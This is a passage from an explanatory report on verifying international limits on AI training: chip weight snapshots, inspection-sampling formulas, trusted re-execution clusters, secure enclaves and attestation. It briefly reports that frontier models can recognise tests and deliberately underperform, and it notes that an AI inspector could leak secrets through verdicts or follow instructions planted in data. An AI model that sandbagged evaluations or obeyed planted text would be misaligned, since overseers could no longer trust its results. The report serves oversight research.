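A cheating Prover might look for a false transcript that matches the shard and differs from the true model everywhere else. Shavit's intuition, offered without proof, is that this would be about as hard as faking the whole model. If the shard includes weights from several layers, it is a small network, and the Prover would need a believable training history for it. The Prover could reuse the shard's true history, but it would then have to invent data that produced exactly the right signals at the shard's edges while the model's error kept falling. The invented weights around the shard would also need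 a believable history.

The firmware can also log the Prover's advance commitment to its settings and batches, which proves that the commitment came before the snapshots.

The Prover has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because without a matching transcript, nobody can tell whether a shard came from a forbidden model or from a student's experiment. Shavit hopes that researchers will find a simpler way to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

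### How many chips to inspect

A large training run leaves snapshots on thousands of chips, and the Verifier needs to find only one of them. Shavit's formula for the number of inspections uses these quantities:

- $H$: the threshold, in arithmetic operations, above which the rules apply
- $a$: the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- $T$: the length of the training run in days
- $C$: the number of chips the Prover owns
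- $f$: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- $T_m$: the monitoring period, which is the number of days after the end of a run within which the Verifier wants to detect it
- $p$: the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
- $s$: the number of chips the Verifier must inspect in each monitoring period

To perform $H$ operations in $T$ days, the Prover needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, which is a fraction $H/(aTC)$ of all the chips it owns. A chip takes no snapshot during a monitoring period with probability $e^{-fT_m}$. The probability that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it is therefore

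$$q=\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)$$

During the run, the Verifier inspects $sT/T_m$ chips. It misses the run only if every one of these inspections fails, which happens with probability $(1-q)^{sT/T_m}$. Setting this to at most $1-p$ and solving for $s$ gives

$$s\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

In one example, a Prover has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and the threshold is 1.27×10²⁶ operations. Each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a year-long run within 30 days of its end. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64×10¹⁹ a day, so reaching the threshold takes 1.47 million chip-days. That is a year's work for about 4,030 chips, or 4.03 per cent of the Prover's stock. The chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot in 30 days is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95 per cent, so $q$ is 0.0403 × 0.95, or 0.0383.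 Dividing $\log 0.1$ by $\log(1-q)$ gives 59 inspections over the year, or about five every 30 days. Shavit's table gives 60.

With a threshold of 5×10²⁶, a year-long run needs about 15,900 chips and $q$ rises to 0.151. The formula then gives 14.1 inspections a year, so reaching 90 per cent would take 15.

These figures apply only to runs of at least twice the threshold. Snapshots from the first $H$ operations can't show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped at the limit. Only later snapshots can, and the formula assumes that the work after the limit also amounts to at least $H$ operations. To catch every run of 1.27×10²⁶ operations, the parties would have to set the limit at half that number, and the Verifier would need about 120 inspections a year. Shavit thinks missing a smaller excess may not matter much, because models improve slowly as computation increases.

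Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they are harder to find. The table shows how many of the 100,000 chips the Verifier would have to inspect, with the other assumptions unchanged. All rows except the last come from Shavit.

| Threshold (operations) | Roughly equivalent to | Chips needed for a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10²³ | GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 | 10 | 24,300 |
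| 2.56×10²⁴ | PaLM, Google's model of 2022 | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9×10²⁴ | a projected model with 280 billion weights | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27×10²⁶ | a projected model with one trillion weights | 4,030 | 60 |
| 5×10²⁶ | (calculated above) | 15,900 | 14 |

The Prover gains little by changing how many chips the run uses and how long it lasts. If it uses half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection is half as likely to find one of them, but the Verifier makes twice as many inspections before the run ends. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots ends up on more chips.

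If each chip were three times as fast as an H100, a forbidden run would need a third as many chips, and the Verifier would need about 180 inspections instead of 60. The formula also errs on the side of caution by assuming that the Prover runs every chip at full speed. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical maximum. At that rate, the run would occupy twice as many H100s, and about 29 inspections would be enough.

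The Verifier can also pause the run less often by doing more inspections. If each chip took a snapshot every 100 days instead of every ten, the run would stop a tenth as often, and the formula gives about 220 inspections a year. This looks worthwhile for a very large cluster.

When several Provers may be pooling their chips, the number of inspections needed grows with their combined stock. For ten million chips and a threshold of 1.27×10²⁶, Shavit's table lists 6,020 inspections a year. For ten million chips three times as fast as an H100 and a threshold of about 10²⁵, Shavit estimated 232,000. This would take about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, so a worldwide system might now have to cover more than ten million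 chips.

### What happens at an inspection

Inspectors who walk through a data centre cannot tell what the chips have computed. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that chips would probably have to keep some kind of activity log for inspections to detect unauthorised training.

In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier draws a chip at random from a register of all the chips the Prover owns. The scheme depends on this register being complete. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one requested, which shows that the Prover still has the chip and has not substituted another. The inspector then compares the hashes stored on the chip with those the Prover reported, and finally looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About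 AI Development*, expect this last check to be easy if the chips are already tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves visible marks.

To hide a run by tampering with chips, a Prover must tamper with every chip that holds a snapshot of it, and any of these could be in the sample. The Prover might instead report the incriminating chips as lost or destroyed. For the year-long run in the example, it would have to report thousands of chips missing, and Shavit proposes an investigation whenever a Prover loses that many.

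Inspectors can examine the chips in the data centre or at a neutral site. Going to the data centre may be cheaper when it contains several of the sampled chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times, as is usual in nuclear arms control. A Prover who doesn't want foreigners in the building can send the chips out, since they generally sit in removable servers. Technicians can take out the storage drives first.

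### Where a forbidden run could still hide

The firmware needs the memory location of the weights, which differs from one training program to another. Locating them is harder when a chip fetches slices of the model from other chips and discards them moments later, because its memory contents change many times within a single step. Shavit suggests letting the Prover declare which region holds the weights and logging a copy of the program with the snapshot. A checker could later compare the program with its source code and confirm the declaration. Alternatively, a server that the Verifier trusts could approve every program before the chip runs it, but this would give the Verifier more control over the Prover's work.

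A determined cheat could keep a harmless model in the declared region and the real weights elsewhere, scrambled to look like ordinary data. Baker and colleagues list this kind of disguise among the main unsolved problems of on-chip verification. The program has to unscramble the weights to use them, so that step should be visible in the code, but nobody has shown that a checker can find it reliably.

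Some work on AI chips is unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation, which fills the memory with numbers that can't be matched to any training transcript. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, developing a re-execution test for it, or showing it to the Verifier if it isn't sensitive. Running a finished model is easier to check because its weights are in the memory, as they are during training.

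Shavit concludes that the parties will have to exempt some chips from taking snapshots until there is a reliable way to recognise other kinds of work. Shavit would also like to exempt chips used for teaching and small experiments. The guarantee then covers only the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. In the example, exempting 5 per cent of the chips would leave the Prover 5,000, which could perform 1.58×10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the threshold. Limiting the connections between exempt chips would make them much less useful for large runs, but the Verifier would need another method to confirm that the limits stayed in place.

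Chips sold before such a system existed leave a similar gap. Many lack the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are. Replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. Shavit suggests permanently attaching an older chip to a host processor that has the features and can manage the logging. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box and could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory. They think one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. They also think snapshots are worth trying on unmodified chips, since even weak logging adds something to the data centre's own records.

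A cheater might also connect unmonitored chips to monitored ones and run the incriminating part of the work on the unmonitored chips. Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips check that every other chip in the cluster runs the required software.

### Who signs the firmware

A Prover could claim to use snapshot firmware but install other firmware. To prevent this, Shavit relies on chips that start only with firmware signed by the manufacturer, and on manufacturers who sign only versions that take snapshots. The chip must also reject older versions, or the Prover could reinstall one that didn't take snapshots. Shavit notes that NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

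The Prover might also install the right firmware shortly before an inspection and remove it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a counter in the chip that can only go up and advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. At random times, the Verifier could also send the chip challenges that only the approved firmware can answer quickly, though this would not work in a data centre cut off from outside networks.

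All of this fails if the manufacturer helps the Prover, for instance by signing firmware that secretly turns the snapshots off. Baker and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of chips and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by working on several copies at once and scanning only the part that handles security. They would then have to confirm that the circuits match the published design and that the design has no hidden function. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key could still approve new firmware at any time, so the parties would also need a way to revoke the key.

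Snapshot firmware also creates a new sabotage risk for the Prover. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip sends each hash to a server that the Verifier trusts, then pauses until the server acknowledges it. A rival who controlled that server could halt the whole cluster by withholding acknowledgements. Storing the hashes on the chip avoids this risk.

### What the Verifier learns, and whether the scheme exists

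The hashes hide the weights, but the reports would show how many chips the Prover owns. Unless the Prover found a way to disguise it, they would also show how many of those chips worked on the same run and for how long. A rival could use this to estimate the size of the Prover's largest training project. The Verifier may also ask how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to decide which segments to repeat. Inspectors who enter the building would also see its layout, cooling and cabling.

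It is unclear whether anyone had built snapshot firmware by late 2026. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimated one to five years to develop it. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies they reviewed had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They knew of $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure add-on hardware of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based mechanisms more generally.

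## Where can secret records be opened and tested?

A Verifier who holds only hashes cannot repeat a training segment. Someone has to load the real weights, data and code onto working chips, and neither side will want the other to do this alone. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar facility that would, in principle, reveal to the Verifier only whether the declared work is correct. They warn that practical security problems could make this hard to achieve. In some situations where states would need such checks, the records would be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

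### One inspection, from challenge to verdict

In Shavit's procedure, an inspector reads a snapshot hash from one of the Prover's chips, and the Prover separately reports the hashes of the matching transcript. Once both are done, the Verifier uses these reports to draw up a challenge, which is a list of what to check. The list includes the training segment that leads up to the snapshot, perhaps some other segments, and a random sample of the training data. A Verifier could also draw up a challenge from hashes of a cluster's network traffic, which Harack and colleagues' "digital perimeters" would record.

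The Prover takes the requested files to the trusted cluster, and the Verifier supplies the hashes. The cluster hashes every file and compares the results with the Verifier's list. If they match, the cluster reruns the segment up to the snapshot, extracts the weights that the inspected chip should have held, and measures how much they differ from the snapshot. The cluster outputs only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation.

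The Prover's own training code has to run inside the cluster, and if that code could read the snapshot, it might copy the expected weights into its output. The software that manages the inspection would therefore have to withhold the snapshot and the later checkpoints until the repetition is complete. Baker and colleagues also suggest testing whether the Prover has engineered its data or code to defeat the checks.

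### Who guards the cluster

The Prover needs to know that its secrets cannot leave the building, and the Verifier needs to know that the verdict is genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore have the Verifier supply, guard and operate the chips, while the Prover, or someone it trusts, controls the room around them. Whoever controls the room makes sure that no cable leads out, shields it against radio waves if necessary, searches the operators for storage devices when they leave, and watches what appears on their screens. A bribe could defeat these measures, but Baker and colleagues point out that the Prover already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

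Shavit would let a neutral third party maintain the cluster, or have both sides oversee it if they cannot agree on a third party. As a precedent, Shavit mentions the secure data centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with sensitive records, although the Bureau both owns those records and runs the centres.

The Prover may still suspect that the Verifier has hidden a transmitter or a memory chip in the equipment. The two sides could buy more servers than they need and choose at random which to use and which the Prover may take apart. If the Verifier has altered five of 100 servers and the Prover examines 50, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the Prover misses all five. If the Verifier has altered only one, the chance of missing it is 50 per cent, and one may be all the Verifier needs. Random selection also doesn't protect against a hidden function in the chip's design,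 because every chip of that type would have it.

After the inspection, the Prover would prefer to destroy the hardware in case it still holds traces of the Prover's weights, while the Verifier would prefer to examine it for signs that the Prover interfered with the test. They could leave it in the building under both sides' seals and reuse it, or examine it together and then destroy it. At $30,000 per chip, destroying the hardware after each inspection would cost $240,000 for eight chips or $9 million for 300.

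AI companies face a milder version of this conflict when outsiders want to test their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says many companies hesitate to give outside testers deep access. Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed a facility for such tests, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it as a model for places where a Prover could replay challenged computations. The design controls everything that leaves the facility and uses secure enclaves, in which the hardware shields the data and signs a statement of what software is running. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture of this kind with three ways to distribute trust between the parties. It rates the enclave technology as ready, but the tools for examining a model's internal signals still have to be built and tested.

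McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a trial by Pour Demain on a platform that their own company sells. The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 chips. Tests that record internal signals ran 33 to 38 per cent slower in an enclave, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. Most of the extra delay came from the way the testing tool feeds instructions to the chips, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could remove some of it.

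### Testing the data and the model against the rules

Re-execution shows that the Prover described its run truthfully, but the run may still break the rules. The trusted cluster therefore also has to test the declared settings, data and model. The settings are the easiest to test, since a program can calculate the total computation or the share of steps that used reinforcement learning.

Shavit proposes testing a random sample of the training data. This works well for rules about proportions, but a sample of a few thousand passages would almost certainly miss a few hundred weapons manuals among 12 trillion tokens.

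The cluster could scan the whole dataset instead. A small classifier with 100 million weights would need about 2.4×10²¹ operations to read 12 trillion tokens. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could do this in about nine days. The Prover would have to bring all of its data, roughly 50 terabytes, and might refuse. It could also disguise forbidden text in ways the classifier might not recognise, for example by writing it in a cipher that the model learns during training.

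Tests of the finished model can reveal a forbidden ability even if the training data looked harmless. Shavit suggests agreed benchmarks, including interactive ones in which the tester first trains the model a little further on a particular task. This extra training matters because models may hide what they can do. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that some deliberately underperform. A government that wanted to pass an inspection could train its model to do this. Further training may bring out a hidden ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests of AI risks are limited, and running them in a more secure building will not remove those limits.

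In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a working example of confidential testing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model ran in an enclave on a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organisation, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it, and the operators shut the enclave down afterwards. In a 2024 trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used the much older GPT-2 and just five rows of test data.

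AVERI could not inspect parts of Google's code and had to rely on Google's own services to check the hardware's signed statement. A rival government would have much less reason to accept this. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the computing does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

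### How much the answers reveal

A pass/fail answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If the Verifier receives $N$ answers and each can take $m$ values, they carry at most

$$N\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

A verdict that the Verifier expected gives it less information. If the Verifier was 99 per cent sure that the Prover would pass, the verdict gives it only 0.08 bits on average.

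The limit rises quickly when anything more than a verdict leaves the cluster:

| What the Verifier receives | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed" or "failed" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Passed", "failed" or "crashed" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| The minute of the day when the verdict arrives | 1,440 | 10.5 bits |
| A model's answer of 500 tokens | 200,000⁵⁰⁰ | 8,800 bits |

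The last row uses a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, which Cankaya and colleagues give as typical. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so they received far more than one bit of information. Such answers reveal little about a model the public can already use, but they could reveal a great deal about a secret military model.

Pass/fail answers can reveal many secrets about a large model, but nobody could use them to copy its weights. Four terabytes of weights contain 32 trillion bits, so copying them would take at least 32 trillion answers. Many other secrets are much smaller, and a Verifier who can choose its questions freely can halve the remaining possibilities each time. Ten questions are enough to find the learning rate among 1,000 candidates, and seven can place a benchmark score within one percentage point. One question can establish whether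 a particular document is in the training data. With 200 questions about different skills, a rival could draw up a fairly detailed profile of the model's abilities.

The timing of a verdict leaks nothing if the cluster releases it at a fixed hour. The Prover may also need to disguise how many chips the test uses and how much power they draw, since both give clues to the model's size. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

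Combining many checks into one verdict reduces the leak further. If the cluster repeats 300 training segments and reports only whether all of them passed, the Verifier receives one bit instead of 300. However, if each honest segment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing because of rounding differences, an honest Prover would fail the combined test 26 per cent of the time. The cluster could repeat any failed segment before reporting. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out that, when running finished models, the Prover can no longer blame a discrepancy on noise once the numbers have to match exactly. If a combined test fails, nine more yes-or-no answers can identify one bad segment among 300.

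### Limited tests, agreed code and AI inspectors

The parties could limit the number of answers the Verifier receives in a year. This would cap how much information can leak, no matter what the tests do, but would make it harder for the Verifier to follow up on suspicions. If several Verifiers each had their own allowance, they could pool their answers, so the limit would have to apply to the total the Prover reveals to all of them.

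A limit on the number of output bits does not control what those bits reveal. For example, a secret test could return "failed" whenever the last digit of the learning rate is odd. If the Prover can read the test code beforehand, it can reject such a test. Baker and colleagues say that a Prover who knows the tests may also be able to predict some of the output and check that nothing else leaves with it. But knowing the tests also lets the Prover prepare its model to pass them. Making the Prover commit to a hash of the model before it sees the tests prevents this. The Prover could still prepare its next model for the same tests, so the Verifier would need new ones each time.

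As a compromise, the parties could agree on the program that runs the tests and let the Verifier keep its questions secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a program that lets the tests run the model but not read individual weights. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The Verifier could still design secret questions to extract information through the verdict, so the parties would also need to limit the number of answers.

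A human inspector can investigate something odd in ways that fixed tests cannot, but can't be made to forget a rival's training code after reading it. Baker and colleagues mention that AI agents could perhaps do this kind of step-by-step testing, and they consider human testers a greater problem for confidentiality. An AI inspector could read the code, look for suspicious data and try different ways to bring out a hidden ability, all inside the cluster. After it reported a verdict of a few bits, the operators would erase the inspector and its notes.

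Both sides would have reason to distrust such an inspector. If the Verifier built it, the Verifier might have trained it to leak secrets through its verdicts, though only a few bits at a time. If the Prover built it, it might overlook violations. The two sides could choose a publicly available model and study it together, but they can't reliably rule out hidden behaviour by examining its weights. The Prover also supplies everything the inspector reads, so it could plant text in the training data that misleads the inspector or gives it instructions.

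Erasing the inspector also makes mistakes harder to correct. If it wrongly reports a failure, the result could be a diplomatic crisis, and nobody could ask the inspector for its reasons. The operators could keep the inspector's notes sealed inside the cluster until the parties have settled any dispute. They could also have a different AI system repeat the inspection, since running the same one again might reproduce the error.

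### How large the cluster must be

Shavit envisages a cluster that can do small amounts of training, but the largest models need hundreds of chips just to fit in memory during training. At 12 bytes for each weight and its optimiser state, a model with two trillion weights takes up 24 terabytes. Holding that much data requires 300 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting space for intermediate results. Testing the finished model requires about 50 H100s if it isn't trained further. Two chips can hold the training state of a model with 8.6 billion weights.

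A cluster of 300 chips would also be fast enough to repeat a small sample of a training run. If the original run used 12,288 chips for 90 days, the cluster could repeat 1 per cent of it in about 37 days at the same efficiency. Repeating 10 per cent within 90 days would require about 1,230 chips. If the Prover first narrowed down each segment on its own chips, as Choi and colleagues propose, the trusted cluster would have to confirm only small pieces. Shavit expects such a cluster to be much easier to maintain.

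If the trusted cluster has fewer chips than the Prover used, an exact comparison is harder because dividing the model differently changes the order of the additions. The cluster would have to compute the missing chips' shares one after another and combine the results in the original order. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could save money by copying only individual pods, the groups of chips that make up a larger cluster.

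The type of chip also matters, and Shavit suggests building a separate trusted cluster for each type. If the trusted cluster used a different type from the Prover's, the Verifier would again have to tolerate small differences, and power measurements would be harder to compare. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the energy used per operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so measurements from the trusted cluster may not apply to the Prover's data centre.

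If the Verifier uses the Prover's type of chip, a hidden function in the chip could detect the test and falsify the result. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding these chips with processors and network equipment that the Verifier trusts. The Prover could also convert its code to run on the Verifier's chips, so the Verifier can check whether the results roughly agree. A third option is to imitate the Prover's chip in software on trusted hardware, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, checking one second of a single chip's work could take nearly three hours.

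## Can secure enclaves on the training chips vouch for the run?

The training chips could record a run as it happens and sign the record, so no trusted cluster would have to repeat part of the run afterwards. Rounding differences between machines would then no longer matter. This approach relies on secure enclaves, which NVIDIA already builds into its data-centre GPUs, so it is closer to existing products than snapshot firmware is. However, the Verifier would have to trust a signature from a chip in the Prover's building.

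### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

A chip signs with a private key, a secret number that it never outputs. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce the signature. Attestation depends on the chip being the only holder.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's enclaves, describes where these keys come from. Each GPU has its own secret fused into its circuits and a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Further certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate, which the company signs itself. No higher authority backs that signature, so anyone who checks an attestation has to trust NVIDIA. Engineers call such a starting point a root of trust.

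The chip also has to establish what software it is running. When it starts, a small program that nobody can change after manufacture loads the next program, which loads the one after that. With secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. With measured boot, each program hashes the next one and adds the hash to a protected register. If the register holds $r$ and the next component is $c$, the new value is

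$$r'=H(r\,\Vert\,H(c))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. NVIDIA's GPUs also derive the key that signs attestations from the fused secret and measurements of the firmware, so changing the measured firmware would change the key.

To request an attestation, the Verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the measurements and this number, which prevents the Prover from reusing an old report. The Verifier follows the certificates up to the root and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. A match shows which software started, but not whether that software has flaws.

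An AI server needs a second enclave in its main processor (CPU), because the CPU handles the network and gives the GPUs their instructions. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the GPU driver runs inside an Intel or AMD enclave. The Verifier therefore relies on at least two companies, and a flaw in the CPU's enclave can undermine the record even if the GPU's enclave is sound.

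### A certificate for a training run

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a prototype that the non-profit Future of Life Institute built with the start-up Mithril Security. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a security component found on most server motherboards. When the server starts, the module records hashes of the firmware and system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and produces a signed document that links them. Anyone who has the data can hash it and check the hash against the document.

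The AICert prototype covers only fine-tuning with publicly available data. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a virtual module, a software version of the hardware component. Its developers had not yet connected it to GPU enclaves, and no third party had audited it. AICert shows how to bind a model to its training inputs, but does not test whether the binding would hold up against a hostile state or keep confidential data secret.

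Baker and colleagues outline how a whole cluster could produce such records, which they call workload certificates. Based on their outline, a certified run could proceed as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the system software that will supervise the cluster, and record its hash.
2. Every CPU and GPU starts this software and attests to it.
3. The Prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations and data packets will hold the weights and the training data.
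4. The supervising software hashes the code, the data and the starting weights. The content stays encrypted outside the enclaves.
5. During the run, the software checks that the weights and data really are where the Prover declared them to be.
6. At the end, the software hashes the finished weights and signs a certificate that lists the hashes, the chips that took part and the chip-hours they used.

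The hashing itself takes little computation. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second needs about 14 hours for the 50 terabytes of text in a run of 12 trillion tokens. If 1,536 eight-GPU servers split the 24-terabyte checkpoint of a model with two trillion weights, each server can hash its share in about 16 seconds at the same speed.

Certificates can also be linked. The LLM-jp-4 team changed its data several times during training, so each stage would have its own certificate, and the hash of one stage's final weights would match the hash of the next stage's starting weights. If a Prover reported one long run as several short ones, the Verifier could use the same links to add up the computation. In reinforcement learning, the software could hash the model's attempts as they are produced, so the Prover would not have to commit to them in advance.

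Enclaves on the training chips could also confirm the hash of the finished model's weights and then test the model, much as in the Gemini trial. This would cover subgoal 1.B without requiring the Prover to take its weights to another building.

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead the Verifier. Baker and colleagues describe training code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. The certificate would correctly list the code, the data and the result, even though the real training happened elsewhere. Catching this requires examining the code. The supervising software could do this, the Verifier could run secret checks in an enclave, or the chips could sign a log for a trusted cluster to examine later.

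Recording only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough, because the Prover could generate training data inside it or take out a forbidden model disguised as harmless output. The supervising software has to recognise weights and data inside the machine even when the Prover has disguised them. Weight snapshots have the same unsolved problem.

The Prover might also delete an incriminating certificate or turn off the enclaves before starting a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues propose making secure boot impossible to disable and having each chip keep a count of its certificates that can only go up. The Verifier could also compare the certified chip-hours with the total available. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and Shavit's example of a forbidden run on 4,030 chips would use 2.9 million of them. The Prover would have to explain a gap of that size, but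 repairs and idle time could account for some of it.

### Which chips can do this, and how much slower they train

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists enclave support on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. A single protected GPU is of little use for frontier training, though, which runs on many chips that constantly exchange weights and gradients. The cables between the chips are outside the enclaves, so the chips have to encrypt everything they send.

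Training across several GPUs with enclaves was very slow in the first measurements. Lee and colleagues tested data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on different examples and combines its gradients with the others' in each step. The gradients travel around a ring of GPUs in pieces. At each stop, the GPU must decrypt the piece, check that nobody has altered it, add its own share, and encrypt the result for the next GPU. The number of stops grows with the number of GPUs. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without enclaves, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Sending gradients in larger packages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

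Enclaves slow training much less on newer hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs with the enclaves on and off, changing nothing else. For a model with 41 billion weights, enclaves increased the time for each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13 per cent. A model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token slowed down by 11 per cent. The calculations ran at full speed, and the entire slowdown came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchanged.

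These figures would add about 10 to 12 days to a 90-day run. With 8-bit arithmetic the slowdown was 24 per cent, which would add about 22 days. Shavit expected Provers to accept a slowdown of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent, so it would be hard to persuade them to accept even the better results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and measured speed but not security. Their results cannot be compared directly with those of Lee and colleagues, because the two teams tested different models and divided the work among the GPUs differently.

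Training across several servers is harder. A GPU can normally send data straight to the server's network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that turning on the enclaves blocks this path, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. The encrypted connection between a GPU and its CPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, while servers of this type typically give each GPU a network link of about 50. A run that depends heavily on these links could slow down by much more than 13 per cent, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. They expect the direct path to return once hardware supports a new standard for admitting network cards to the protected area.

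NVIDIA has extended the protection from a single server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade fair in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system is in full production and claims it runs almost as fast with the protection on as with it off. A run on 12,288 chips would still need 171 of these racks, and the connections between racks would also need protection.

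The enclaves also make it harder for engineers to tune a training run across thousands of chips. NVIDIA disables detailed timing and performance tracing inside them because these tools could leak protected data.

### When the suspect owns the building

Confidential computing was developed for cloud customers who run their own programs on rented servers and want to hide their data from the company operating them. In an AI agreement, the Prover runs the servers, writes the program and owns the data, so it needs no such protection. The Verifier needs the enclave to stop the Prover from falsifying the record, and the Prover may have government laboratories, years to work and thousands of identical chips to practise attacks on.

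NVIDIA's security model, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, assumes that an attacker may control all the host's software and read the cables between chips, but treats the inside of each CPU and GPU package as safe. It also excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing and power use. A state that owns the hardware could try to get inside the packages and exploit side channels.

Attacks published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from fully updated Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Both companies maintain that their enclaves are not designed to resist such attacks. That limit may be reasonable for customers of a well-guarded cloud data centre, but it excludes the attack that matters most to the Verifier, since a Prover with a stolen key can sign a certificate for a run that never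 took place.

The value of a stolen key depends on what the Verifier requires. If the Verifier accepts a certificate from any genuine chip, one key is enough to forge the history of any model. If the Verifier instead registers every chip's public key and requires a separate account of each chip's hours, the Prover would have to break the enclaves on every server in the hidden run, or about 500 servers with eight GPUs each in Shavit's example. An inspector who examined 73 chips at random out of 100,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from those servers, but the inspection would be useless if the attack left no visible traces. Revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody has noticed the theft.

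Enclaves also have ordinary flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and roots of trust. Security experts they interviewed often recommended reserving a separate part of the chip for security functions, because a small, single-purpose circuit is easier to check. NVIDIA's GPUs instead run these functions on a processor that is also used for other tasks. Some products have improved under sustained attack, such as the iPhone. Hobbyists used to break its start-up protection regularly. But Baker and colleagues think current AI chips and the next generation are unlikely to be robust enough.

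The supervising software may be easier to secure than the chip. The layer that separates programs from one another can be written in tens of thousands of lines of code, so both sides could read all of it. They might also be able to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Linux, by comparison, has millions of lines, and researchers have found more than a thousand security flaws in it in recent years.

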